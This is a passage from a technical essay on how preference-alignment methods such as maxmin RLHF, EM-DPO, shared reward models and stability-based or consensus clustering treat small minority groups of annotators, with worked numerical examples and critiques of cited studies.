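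Creel and Hellman object when many employers use the same test, because an applicant who fails it is shut out of much of the job market. They think a harm that serious needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even a rule that serves the employers well may not be justified. They therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for example by choosing at random among equally good models for each one.

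On this argument, a developer with two equally good fits doesn't wrong the losing minority merely by picking one without a reason. But if the developer advertises that its training protects the worst-off minority, people can fairly object when the protected group is just whichever cluster came out lowest in a single run.

Scale also matters, because the developer draws the seed once and the result affects every user. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) uses the systemic exclusion rate, which is the share of people who get a negative outcome from every decision-maker. Suppose each fit is equally likely to protect the people who like short answers or the people who like a casual tone. If five developers each use their own seed, the chance that none of them protects a given group is 1/32, or about 3%, compared with 50%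 if all five build on one developer's model.

Independent seeds therefore spread the losses across groups, but they don't help a group that gets lost for reasons other than the seed. If five developers use the same noisy labels and the same weights for cluster size, their models may all merge the same small minority into a larger cluster, whatever their seeds.

The seriousness of the harm depends on what people lose. Creel and Hellman are concerned with jobs and loans, and accept that the complaint is weaker where less is at stake. Someone whose moral outlook is missing from a widely used model's advice on medical care or schooling has a stronger complaint than someone who dislikes long answers and can ask for shorter ones. It also matters whether the arbitrary choice changes the final outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions,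 notes that there has been little evidence on this for decisions made with the help of predictive models. For maxmin training, we would need to know how much users' responses change when a different cluster is protected.

### The seed as a lottery

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares an arbitrary choice in model design to a coin flip by the developer. The comparison is meant as a criticism, but people often flip coins to be fair. Jain and colleagues describe the philosopher John Broome's theory, in which a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they get it. When there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery gives each claimant a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. Stronger claims should get better chances, but a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance.

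The developer has a reasonable defence if two minorities have equally strong claims and no policy can fully serve both. A fixed rule, such as always keeping the best-fitting run, could disappoint the same minority in every new version of the model. Using a new seed each time gives both minorities a chance and leaves no room for favoritism. On some accounts, it doesn't matter that the seed fully determines a computer's "random" numbers. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, reports David Wasserman's view that it is enough if nobody can tell in advance who will win. On this view, one could even allocate a good by whether a newly discovered star cluster has an odd or even number of stars.

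Lotteries need not make allocation much less accurate either. Jain and colleagues used Swiss unemployment records to simulate allocating places on a support program to a quarter of the people by partial lottery. They trained 11 models on random samples of the data. People whom all 11 models put in the top quarter for risk of long-term unemployment got a place automatically. The remaining places went by lottery, with each person's chance weighted by the share of models that put them in the top quarter. With one type of model, random forests, the lottery decided 32% of the places. The share of places going to people who remained unemployed for at least a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

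This lottery started from a list of people and a calculated chance for each of them. Choosing a seed involves neither. The seed helps to form the clusters in a maxmin method, so the claimants aren't settled before the draw. This matters less if claims belong to individuals, who exist whatever the seed, than if they belong to outlooks, because the seed then partly determines which outlooks can enter the draw.

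Spiekermann argues that a good lottery lets us truthfully tell the loser, "you could easily have won". A coin toss passes this test, but giving the good to whoever was conceived on an even date does not, even if the odds are equal, because a person conceived on another date would almost certainly have had different genes and been somebody else. People who like a casual tone and lose protection to those who like short answers could easily have won it with another seed. But a minority that the majority cluster absorbs under every seed was never in a lottery, because no seed would have protected it.

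Even groups with some chance of being protected may not have a suitable chance. Their chances depend on how many starting points lead to a fit that gives them their own cluster, and on whether that cluster's estimated reward is the lowest, neither of which reflects the strength of their claims. In the ten invented refits, annotator A was protected seven times and annotator J twice, but nothing suggests that A's claim was three and a half times as strong. Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that we have reason to prefer a constructed lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased, and random initialization is much closer to the natural kind.

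A lottery is sometimes inappropriate. Brad Hooker objected to Broome that it would be very unfair if someone who stood to lose a finger won a lottery for a medicine that another person needed to survive. If one minority is clearly much worse off than another, its protection shouldn't depend on a draw.

Choosing a seed privately also lacks the openness of a public draw. For a public draw, the blog Educated Guesswork recommends publishing the numbered list of names, the algorithm and the method for computing the seed. The seed must be verifiable, unpredictable and beyond the control of anyone likely to cheat. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, selects volunteers for its nominating committee using numbers such as lottery results or the last digits of stock prices. A developer who chooses a seed privately can keep trying new ones. If each seed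 has a 20% chance of protecting the group the developer prefers, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten seeds will protect it. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a similar problem in fairness audits, where design and evaluation choices let someone "hack" the metric. Even an honest developer who keeps the run with the best benchmark score may favor one minority without knowing it.

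A developer could make the process open by publishing the code and a fingerprint of the labels, then taking the seed from next week's lottery numbers. The developer could also collect the different fits and draw among them with agreed probabilities. But even a fair draw might not be the best way to choose. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that when we can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the fair procedure, but we should save the five because the greater good outweighs fairness.

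A more basic objection is that lotteries are for goods that can't be divided, and protection often can be divided. One answer can be both short and casual, and the two groups competed only because the fit had two clusters. Lazenby (2014) argues against Broome that a lottery's contribution to fairness should count only after fairness in the outcome. On that view, the developer should look for a policy that serves both minorities before leaving anything to chance. If the minorities want opposite things, such as blunt and tactful answers to the same question, some randomness may be unavoidable. But a language model can produce each kind of answer half the time, so the developer can hold a separate lottery in every conversation instead of one for everybody.

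## Soft assignment and shared reward models

Soft assignment splits a borderline annotator's labels between clusters, so a tiny change in a reward model no longer moves all of that annotator's labels from one cluster to another. This removes one source of instability, but several others remain.

### Dividing one annotator between two clusters

EM-DPO, the soft-assignment method of Chidambaram and colleagues, gives annotator $i$ the following probability of belonging to cluster $k$:

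$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{label } j)}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{label } j)}.$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the cluster's current share of the population, and $P_k$ is the probability of a label under that cluster's rewards. EM-DPO has no separate reward models, so it uses $\beta \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward, where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's policy.

Take the annotator whose five labels had a probability of 0.121 under the first cluster and 0.101 under the second. EM-DPO starts with equal shares, which puts the annotator 55% in the first cluster. If that cluster's share later grows to 80%, the calculation becomes

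$$\gamma_{i,1} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.121}{0.8 \times 0.121 + 0.2 \times 0.101} = 0.83.$$

In the refitting step, each of this annotator's labels has a weight of 0.83 in the first cluster's training and 0.17 in the second's. Each cluster's new share is the average of all annotators' membership in it.

Suppose the first cluster's model changes slightly and gives the annotator's last label a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9. The product falls from 0.121 to 0.094, so hard assignment moves the annotator entirely to the second cluster. With soft assignment and equal shares, membership in the first cluster only falls from 55% to 48%.

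Protection changes just as gradually. When Chidambaram and colleagues combine their clusters into one policy, they calculate each annotator's weight by multiplying the annotator's membership in each cluster by that cluster's weight and adding the results. If the clusters have protective weights of 1/6 and 5/6, this annotator's weight rises from 0.47 to 0.51. Under hard assignment it would jump from 0.17 to 0.83.

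Soft membership doesn't settle which cluster is worst off, though, because that still depends on the reward offsets.

### What soft assignment changes and what it doesn't

Soft assignment can dissolve some false minorities. In the earlier population where all 100 people held the majority's preference, hard assignment produced an opposing cluster of about 16 people, whose reward model gave the minority's side a probability of 64%. If soft assignment starts from that result, with a very large sample of the same kind of people, the probability falls to 55% after one pass and 49% after three. It keeps moving towards 30%, the rate at which everybody picks that side. With only 100 people, chance patterns in the labels can preserve some of the difference between the clusters.

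Under soft assignment, the starting point matters as much as before. Jin and colleagues describe bad local optima in this setting, and a run can still get stuck on a division by length when a division by tone would fit better.

Many labels per person also make soft assignment behave like hard assignment. Suppose one cluster's model gives each of a person's labels a probability 1.2 times as high as the other cluster's model does. If the clusters have equal shares, the person's weight in the better-fitting cluster is 71% after five labels and 99.7% after 32. This helps if the reward models are right, but if they're wrong, it places the person in the wrong cluster just as firmly.

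When annotators give few labels, majority members whose cluster is uncertain contribute to the minority's reward. In the 95/5 population with five labels each, a true minority member has an average weight of only 31% in the minority cluster, even when the reward models and cluster shares are correct. A majority member has an average weight of 3.6% in that cluster, but there are 19 times as many majority members, so they supply 69% of its total weight.

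This leakage doesn't by itself bias the reward. Majority members whose labels happen to favor the minority's side replace minority members whose labels don't, so the weighted labels still favor that side 70% of the time, as they should. But this balance depends on the shares and reward models being right. With equal shares, as at the start of EM-DPO, majority members would supply 86% of the weight, and the next refit would estimate that the minority prefers its side only 54% of the time. Later passes may correct this, but EM-DPO's experiments stopped after five.

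### The four-country experiment

For the opinion-poll experiment described earlier, Chidambaram and colleagues drew their simulated users' answers from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of poll results by country, and used a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected response. The table shows how often the best policy in each set picked the preferred answer for new users.

| Accuracy (%) | Britain (15% of users) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
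|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, four clusters | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| k-means, two clusters | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| One policy for everybody | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Countries known in advance | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

Britain, the smallest group, scored 2.9 points higher than under the single policy, while Indonesia and Mexico scored slightly lower. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, its standard error is almost three points, so all of these differences could easily be noise.

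The comparison with k-means doesn't isolate the effect of soft assignment. K-means grouped users by the average embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's content) of the answers they preferred, while EM-DPO grouped them by how well each policy predicted their choices. EM-DPO also used four clusters and k-means only two, and picking the best of four policies for each country gives more chances of a good score than picking the best of two. With 32 labels per user, most of EM-DPO's memberships may have been close to 0 or 1 anyway, which is nearly hard assignment. A cleaner test would run the same EM procedure twice from the same starting point, once with soft assignment and once with hard.

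EM-DPO did have clearly larger reward margins, meaning that its policies favored the preferred answers more strongly. Its margins ranged from 0.85 to 1.62, compared with 0.75 to 1.31 for k-means and 0.73 to 1.30 when the researchers knew the countries. The larger margins may mean that EM-DPO found structure within the countries. But because accuracy was the same, they could also mean that the policies had trained for longer and become more confident.

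Chidambaram and colleagues combine the clusters by minimax regret, but a maxmin step is possible too. It would apply to the rewards implied by the cluster policies. For these rewards, the average reward less the KL penalty simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

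The maxmin policy then minimizes its largest divergence from any cluster's policy. This sets the reward offsets, but only by convention. In the earlier two-response example, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the maxmin policy would produce response A 67% of the time instead of 50%, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

### Traits that groups share

Small clusters have another problem that soft assignment doesn't solve, which is that they have few labels to learn from. Mukherjee and colleagues let them borrow from everybody else's. They write a group's reward weights as

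$$\theta_u = B\,w_u,$$

where the columns of $B$ are $K$ preference traits common to the whole population and $w_u$ is the group's own mix of them. The entries of $w_u$ are non-negative and sum to one. All labels help to estimate the traits, and only the mix has to come from the group itself. With 1,280 features and 16 traits, a group's own labels have to determine 15 numbers instead of 1,280.

This should make a small group's estimated reward more stable when the traits are right. Mukherjee and colleagues go further, with a bound in which every group's error shrinks with the square root of the total number of labels, however few come from that group. This can't be true in general, because a group with a single label would get the same guarantee as everyone else, and one label isn't enough to estimate how the group weighs the traits. The proof starts with each group's error on its own pairs,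 then replaces that error with one group's error on everybody's pairs.

The experiments had two groups and at least two traits. With as many traits as groups, each trait can be one group's reward function. The best joint fit is then the same as two separate fits, so sharing imposes no restriction. Mukherjee and colleagues still report higher scores for small minorities, probably because of the training process. The majority's labels keep updating the shared layer, and the minority's reward changes with it even when the minority's own labels produce few updates. The researchers also chose two traits for the film reviews after comparing scores for several values of $K$, a setting that MaxMin-RLHF doesn't have.

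When there are fewer traits than groups, sharing restricts the fit and can erase what is distinctive about a minority. Suppose 47.5% of labels come from people who want only brevity, 47.5% from people who want only formality, and 5% from people who want only citations, all equally strongly. Suppose also that a two-trait model is fitted by minimising the squared error in the groups' reward weights, counting each group in proportion to its labels. The best fit gives the third group only 5% of its true weight on citations. It also gives that group nearly half the brevity group's weight on brevity and nearly half the formality group's weight on formality, although its members care about neither.

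Because this is the unique best fit, runs with different seeds would agree on it, so the group's reward would look stable even though it is wrong. A third trait would solve the problem here, but in practice nobody knows how many traits a population has. One check is to compare the shared model with a separate model for the group on held-out labels, especially on questions where the group differs from the others.

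A shared model can also represent each person as a list of numbers, as Shashidhar and colleagues did for 21 annotators. With eight numbers per person, the most similar pair they highlight had a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. If the lists were random, about one of the 210 possible pairs would be at least that similar. With 16 numbers per person, they highlight different pairs, with similarities of up to 0.45, which about seven random pairs would exceed. They formed their two clusters from the longer lists, so those clusters may reflect little more than chance.

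A maxmin step can be applied to a shared representation as well as to separate reward models, with $B w_u$ as each group's reward. Mukherjee and colleagues do this for known groups. They also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, but it depends on the total number of labels, so it is the same for every group and can't change which group has the lowest reward. A penalty based on the number of labels from each group would be larger for small groups and make the objective more likely to protect them.

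### Clustering with very little feedback

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* combines a shared representation with clustering, so the groups don't have to be known in advance. Its method, PREC, first trains a shared encoder to predict how a robot's movements will change its state. This stage uses no preference labels, so labelling mistakes can't affect the encoder. PREC then freezes the encoder and uses EM to assign users to clusters and fit a small reward model for each cluster.

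The assignment is almost hard. Each user's labels have a weight of 1 in their own cluster and 0.05 in every other cluster, which keeps a reward model from depending entirely on two or three people. The paper proves that, with fixed cluster shares, each pass improves or maintains a single objective. As with ordinary EM, different starting points may still lead to different clusters.

The researchers simulated 30 users who judged short clips of robot movement as good or bad. Each user had their own weights on three qualities, such as stable posture and keeping to a target speed. The table shows silhouette scores with 50 labels per user, averaged over four simulated robots. The scores use the users' true weights, so a high score means that users in the same cluster had similar preferences.

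| Method | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each user, then clustering | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| k-means on liked and disliked clips | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| k-means using the three true qualities | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| k-means on weights estimated for those qualities | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC's advantage is small with two clusters and large with five. The last two k-means baselines even used information about the true qualities that PREC lacked. Pooling labels while forming the clusters seems to work better than first estimating each person's preferences from 50 labels. The scores don't measure whether the same users would be grouped together in another run.

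The paper also compares PREC with a version that has no leak, which is closer to a test of hard assignment than the four-country experiment. Each user gets the policy trained for their cluster, and the score is the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users. The leak raised this average for all four robots, with the largest gain from 0.364 to 0.481 and the smallest from 0.565 to 0.574. Without the shared encoder, the leak raised the average for two robots and lowered it for the other two.

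A fixed leak affects small clusters most. In a population of 100 with a correctly identified minority of five, the other 95 people contribute as much weight to the minority's cluster as 4.75 members would. If the minority picks its side 70% of the time and the majority picks the other side equally often, the minority's reward model would learn only a 50.5% preference for the minority's side. A maxmin objective could still give most of its weight to this nearly flat reward.

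The researchers varied the number of labels per user for one of the robots. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC did much better overall than individual models or a single model for everyone. But the single model gave the worst-off 30% the highest or nearly the highest satisfaction when labels were few, and fell behind only when there were more. With 500 labels per user, individual models had the highest average satisfaction. So with very little feedback, even a method that finds sensible clusters may not be the best way to help the people who are worst off.

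PREC has no maxmin step, but one could train a single policy to raise the lowest of its cluster rewards. Its good-or-bad labels would help with the offset problem, because a reward of zero means that the cluster's members call a clip good half the time, and adding a constant would change the predicted labels. Comparing reward levels between clusters then makes sense if everyone means the same thing by "good". The simulated users all had the same threshold for calling a clip good, but real people's thresholds may differ, and a maxmin objective could then protect whoever is hardest to please.

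### Reward functions that belong to nobody in particular

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without groups altogether. They argue that people's preferences depend too much on context for fixed clusters to describe them. Their method uses several reward functions with weights $\alpha_j$, and each function votes for the response it scores higher. The predicted share of annotators who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

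$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big].$$

A weighted set of reward functions is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer one response matches the true share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 30% of annotators prefer the first response, functions with a total weight of 0.3 should prefer it. This requires several people's votes on each pair but not their identities.

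A fairly small set of reward functions can come close. Drawing $k$ annotators at random and weighting their true reward functions equally gives an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$, so some set of 25 functions has an average squared error of 0.01 or less. Such a low average doesn't guarantee that a small minority is represented, because leaving out 5% of the population adds at most 0.05 to the error in any predicted share, or 0.0025 when squared.

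Removing outliers makes this worse. Halpern and colleagues give each reward function a disagreement score, the chance that it disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair, and prove that removing functions with unusually high scores needn't harm calibration much. Suppose 95% of people agree on everything and the other 5% disagree with them on some questions. The minority's reward function would have 19 times the majority's disagreement score, so it would be among the first removed, even if it described the minority's preferences perfectly.

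Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build one step by step, training each new function to correct the error left by the previous ones. On four datasets, two to four functions were enough to match the votes better than any single function that always puts its whole vote on one side. That standard is easy to beat, because such a function can't represent a 60/40 split, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can. Two of the datasets had only about four annotators per pair. A 5% minority would appear in 19% of panels of four, usually as one dissenting vote that looks just like a mistake.

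One can still apply a maxmin step to the reward functions, but the function with the lowest reward needn't describe any actual group. A function that corrects its predecessors' errors may represent a combination of views that no annotator holds. Halpern and colleagues don't try to recover the true groups because different populations can produce the same votes.

The earlier population in which 20% prefer short answers and 30% prefer a casual tone shows why this matters. If every pair differs only in length or only in tone, both of these sets are perfectly calibrated:

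| Reward function | Weight in the first set | Weight in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Short and casual | 20% | 0 |
| Short and formal | 0 | 20% |
| Long and casual | 10% | 30% |
| Long and formal | 70% | 50% |

Suppose each function adds one point for each preference an answer satisfies and subtracts one for each it doesn't. Without a KL penalty, a policy of always writing long, casual answers achieves the highest possible minimum reward in the first set, which is zero. In the second set, that policy scores −2 under the short-and-formal function, while always writing long, formal answers achieves a minimum of zero. The votes are identical in both cases, so a maxmin objective could favor either policy depending on which set the fitting procedure happens to return.

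Halpern and colleagues instead suggest showing users several answers, letting them choose a policy, or picking a reward function's policy at random with probability equal to the function's weight. With random picks, nobody has to decide which function is worst off. The policy for a function with a weight of 5% would produce about 5% of the responses, which is proportional representation rather than priority for the worst-off.

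## Selecting and combining runs by stability

Soft assignment and shared reward models change how a single run works. A developer can instead accept that runs differ, fit many, and select one or combine them. The simplest version keeps the run that fits the labels best. More complex versions look for clusters that recur across runs.

### Many restarts

To use restarts, a developer runs EM from many starting points on the same labels. For each run, they add up the log-probabilities that each reward model assigns to the labels from the annotators in its cluster. They keep only the run with the highest total.

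Von Luxburg's overview of the theory, *Clustering stability* (2010), distinguishes jumping, in which a procedure ends in different local optima, from jittering, in which the boundaries of one solution shift a little from sample to sample. Restarts change only the starting point and reuse the same annotators and labels, so they reduce jumping but not jittering. They don't correct reward offsets either. The run with the highest likelihood can also be degenerate, as Rozza and colleagues found with their ensembles of language models.

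If each start succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ starts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Under the limits implied by Jin and colleagues' nested mixtures, a 95% chance of at least one success requires at least 5 starts for four groups, 36 for eight and about 3,000 for sixteen. Those mixtures are worst cases, so preference data may need far fewer.

Better starting points also help, though some ways of choosing them are bad for minorities. Von Luxburg describes a scheme for k-means that draws about $k \log k$ preliminary centres from the data, runs one step, and drops every centre that attracts less than about $1/(k \log k)$ of the data, which removes centres that sit on outliers. It then picks $k$ of the remaining centres, each as far as possible from those already chosen. The simple form of the scheme assumes clusters of similar size. With five clusters, it would start from eight centres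 and drop any with less than about 12% of the data, so a distinct minority of 5% would lose its centre after the first step.

### Stability-based selection

The next method asks which number of clusters gives similar results on different people. Lange, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions*, present it as a general check on clusterings. The steps are in an earlier conference paper, *Stability-Based Model Selection* by Lange, Braun and colleagues. Applied to annotators, they are:

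1. Split the annotators at random into two halves of equal size.
2. Fit $k$ clusters to each half separately.
3. Use the first half's reward models to assign the people in the second half, so that each of them has two cluster numbers, $a_i$ from the first half's fit and $b_i$ from their own.
4. Match the two numberings with the Hungarian algorithm and count the people whose assignments still differ.
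5. Repeat for many splits and average.
6. Do this for each $k$, choose the $k$ with the least disagreement relative to chance, and refit on everybody.

The disagreement for a given $k$ is

$$S_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\tau} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\tau(a_i) \neq b_i\big]\Big],$$

where $\tau$ ranges over the ways of renumbering the clusters and $n$ is the number of people in the second half. Random assignments disagree about half the time with two clusters and 80% of the time with five, so the raw figures aren't comparable. Dividing by the random level turns a disagreement of 10% into 0.20 for two clusters and 0.125 for five. The halves must not share people, because shared people would make the fits look more alike than they are.

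Lange and colleagues tried the method on gene measurements from 72 leukemia samples. The three-cluster solution matched the known types of 66 of them.

The method tests whether the clusters depend on which annotators happened to take part. Because each half is fitted from its own starting point, it also detects some of the instability caused by initialization. It selects the number of clusters rather than a particular run, so the final refit can still get stuck in a bad optimum and needs its own restarts.

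### Consensus clustering

Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, combine the runs instead of choosing between them. They developed the method for gene data and typically used 500 runs, each on a random 80% of the items. For every pair of annotators, one would calculate

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of runs in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a cluster}}{\text{number of runs that include both}}.$$

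A second clustering uses this matrix. It starts with each annotator in a separate group, repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average $M_{ij}$ between them, and stops when $k$ groups are left. A maxmin method would then fit one reward model to each group. Cluster numbers don't need to be matched across runs. The runs can differ in their starting points, their annotators or both, so the method covers both sources of instability.

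Combining runs can recover groups that no single run found. In the earlier population, some people like short answers and some like a casual tone. If half the runs divide it by length and half by tone, two people with the same pair of preferences are in the same cluster in every run, two who share one preference are together in half the runs, and two who share neither are never together. If we ask for four groups, the second clustering returns the four types exactly, although every run had only two clusters. If we ask for two, the divisions by length and by tone tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides between them.

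The final partition can also look much more stable than the runs behind it. In the ten invented refits of annotators A to L, A, B and C share a cluster in every run, and D joins them in six. Each pair among J, K and L shares a cluster in only four runs, and J is with G, and with H, just as often. Asked for three groups, consensus clustering still returns the original clusters, A–D, E–I and J–L. Monti and colleagues therefore also report the average $M_{ij}$ across each cluster's pairs. Here it would be 0.80 for A–D and 0.40 for J–L, a difference that a developer would hide by passing on only the partition.

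The soft-assignment version of consensus uses each run's probability that two annotators belong to the same cluster. This makes borderline annotators look unstable even when their membership probabilities are the same in every run. Two annotators who each belong 55% to one cluster and 45% to another in every run get a consensus of only $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$.

### A unique optimum without any groups

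These methods assume that a recurring result reflects real groups. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) explains how stable clusters can arise without real groups, as in Dolnicar and Leisch's example of phone customers. It analyzes how procedures that choose the clustering with the best score on some objective behave as the sample grows. If one clustering has the best score, every large sample leads to it, and the procedure is stable. The procedure is unstable if several clusterings tie because the data are symmetric, since small differences between samples then determine which one is chosen. *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, by Ben-David, Pál and Simon, later fully characterized the stability of k-means in terms of the number of optimal solutions.

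K-means is stable for every $k$ on points spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though they contain no groups, because its only best solution is to cut the line into $k$ equal pieces. In another of their examples, the points fill two separate blocks of equal weight, and we run k-means with $k = 3$. The result is unstable because k-means must split one block and can split either equally well. If we make one block very slightly heavier, k-means always splits that one, so the result looks stable even though three is still the wrong number of clusters.

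The same can happen with preference labels. In the population from the earlier example, everyone holds the majority's preference, gives five labels and picks the majority's side 70% of the time. Under hard assignment without weights for cluster size, the best division into two clusters separates the 47% of people who took the minority's side at least twice from those who did so once or never. Its average loss per label is 0.537, compared with 0.544 if the cutoff is one label and 0.561 if it is three, the division EM reached in that example. With enough annotators and a procedure that finds the best fit, fitting each half of any split gives the same cutoff, so both fits assign everyone to the same clusters. Stability-based selection would therefore find perfect agreement even though the two groups don't exist.

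Instability is just as ambiguous. If 20% of people like short answers and 30% like a casual tone, the division by tone is the unique best fit. An ideal procedure would return it every time. If both shares were 30%, the two divisions would tie and the result would vary between samples, even though the taste for short answers is equally real in both cases.

This objection may not fully apply to the procedures people actually use. Von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, later called part of the result an artifact of assuming that the procedure always finds the best solution, which ordinary k-means doesn't always do. If k-means has more centres than there are groups, it splits one group in some runs and another group in others, and this jumping shows that there are too many centres. The proof covers only two well-separated clouds on a line, but she expects the pattern to be more general. Jittering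 also gives some information. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that a clustering can't be very unstable if few data points lie near its boundaries, though they also found stable clusterings whose boundaries run through crowded regions.

This complicates combining the first two methods, because restarts bring a procedure closer to the ideal one, for which stability is least informative about the number of clusters. It seems sensible to measure how much the individual restarts disagree before discarding any.

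Even on the more optimistic view, stability is mainly useful for detecting too many clusters. Von Luxburg concludes that with too few, the result may be stable or unstable depending on small details of the data. In her example, k-means fits two clusters to three clouds of points. It nearly always merges the same two clouds when all three have equal weight, but the merger varies from run to run when one has 60% of the weight and the others have 20% each. Having too few clusters matters most to a minority, because that is when a larger cluster absorbs it.

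A partial remedy is to compare the stability of the real data with that of data known to contain no groups. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) adds such a reference to consensus clustering, because the original method tends to find too many clusters, including many false ones. For preference labels, one could fit a single reward model to everybody, simulate annotators who all follow it, and cluster them the same way. In the population with one shared preference, the simulated annotators' clusters would be as stable as the real ones, which would show that the stability is not evidence of separate groups. However, von Luxburg notes that in her experience such corrections often made no difference, and that nobody had compared the protocols thoroughly.

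### Small clusters

Selecting by stability can also miss real groups if they are small. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 45% and 5% of the annotators. With two clusters, every fit puts the 5% in with the 45%, so the fits on the two halves always agree. With three clusters, the fit on each half isolates the minority 80% of the time and otherwise splits the largest group into two equal parts. In 32% of splits, only one of the two fits isolates the minority, and they then disagree about 30% of the people. Even if the fits agree completely in all other splits, the average disagreement is about 10%, or 0.14 after dividing by the random level. Two clusters score zero, so the stability criterion selects them, and the minority gets no reward model of its own even though the three-cluster fits isolated it 80% of the time.

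Lange and colleagues saw a mild form of this in simulated data with three groups. Their method correctly chose three clusters, but a two-cluster solution also did well because the fits consistently merged the two smaller groups.

Splitting the annotators in half leaves fewer members of a small group in each sample, on average, than bootstrap sampling does. If five of 100 annotators belong to a minority, one half of every split contains at most two of them, and in 36% of splits one half contains at most one. The 80% samples used in consensus clustering contain two or fewer of the five only about 5% of the time.

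But gentler sampling doesn't guarantee that consensus clustering finds small groups. Monti and colleagues applied consensus clustering to 90 samples of normal tissue from 13 organs and cell types, with between 3 and 12 samples of each. It indicated seven clusters with one underlying algorithm and four or five with another. Most of the seven combined several known types, even though the researchers had already restricted the data to genes that distinguish those types. They attribute this to the small number of samples per type rather than to the method. In data on childhood leukemia with six known subtypes, one unusual sample formed its own cluster, so dividing the data into six clusters didn't cleanly separate two of the subtypes. Similarly, a single unusual annotator could take up a cluster and leave a minority merged with another group.

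The obvious reply is to lower the stability threshold for small clusters. A developer could simulate a population known to contain a minority of the suspected size, with the same number of labels per person and the same noise, and measure how stable the procedure is. For the true minority of 20 in the earlier simulation, the benchmark would be an overlap of 0.37 between sessions instead of a fixed 0.75.

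The expected overlap is 0.18 for a true minority of five and 0.09 when there is no minority. A threshold low enough to admit the group of five would often admit a cluster of people who merely made similar mistakes. Adjusting for size removes an unfair standard, but it adds no evidence about which clusters are true minorities.

### More labels from uncertain people

The other reply is to put off the decision and ask more questions. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, combine clustering with extra questions, although they don't use a maxmin objective. They first estimate each person's reward weights $\hat\theta_u$ from that person's own labels, along with a margin of error $c_u$. The margin depends on whichever direction in the features the labels cover worst. The method connects two people only if

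$$\|\hat\theta_u - \hat\theta_v\| < \hat\gamma - \alpha\,(c_u + c_v),$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the largest difference the developer is willing to accept and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. With $\hat\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$ and margins of 0.1 each, two people connect if their estimates are less than 0.3 apart. With margins of 0.3 each, the right side is negative, and they stay apart however similar they look.

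This method leaves a person with few labels alone until there is good evidence about them, whereas the usual default is to assign them to the nearest cluster. This prevents absorption, but gives a poor reward estimate for anyone who stays alone. If $\hat\gamma$ is no larger than the true gap between groups, the method also avoids connecting people from different groups, with high probability.

The second stage asks one user further questions, choosing at each step the pair of responses that differ most in directions the existing labels cover poorly. If those labels leave out just one of $d$ directions, a well-chosen question can be worth up to $d$ ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on 42 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, starting with 20% of the data and then asking 500 questions. The resulting policy's shortfall from the best policy was 57.5% smaller than with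 randomly chosen questions and 87.6% smaller than with actively chosen questions but no labels from other users. On simulated users the reductions were 18.0% and 58.7%. The real users' best policy is unknown, so Liu and colleagues approximated it by fitting the full dataset.

The results show that carefully chosen questions improve one person's reward estimate, but the clusters were already fixed when the questions began, so the results don't show that questions can determine which cluster a person belongs to. Each person in the study also had 1,000 labels, far more than in most preference datasets. Aouad and colleagues' simulated users had five each.

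Questions meant to settle cluster membership should be ones on which the clusters' reward models disagree, and they should go to the people whose position matters most. Suppose each person in the 95/5 population has given five labels, and some now answer ten more questions on the disputed issue. As before, the reward models are correct, everyone picks their own group's side 70% of the time, and clusters are not weighted by size.

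| Who answers ten more questions | Extra labels | Contamination | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 79% | 16% |
| The 20 people in the minority cluster | about 200 | 42% | 18% |
| The 44 people whose labels split 3–2 | about 440 | 57% | 7% |
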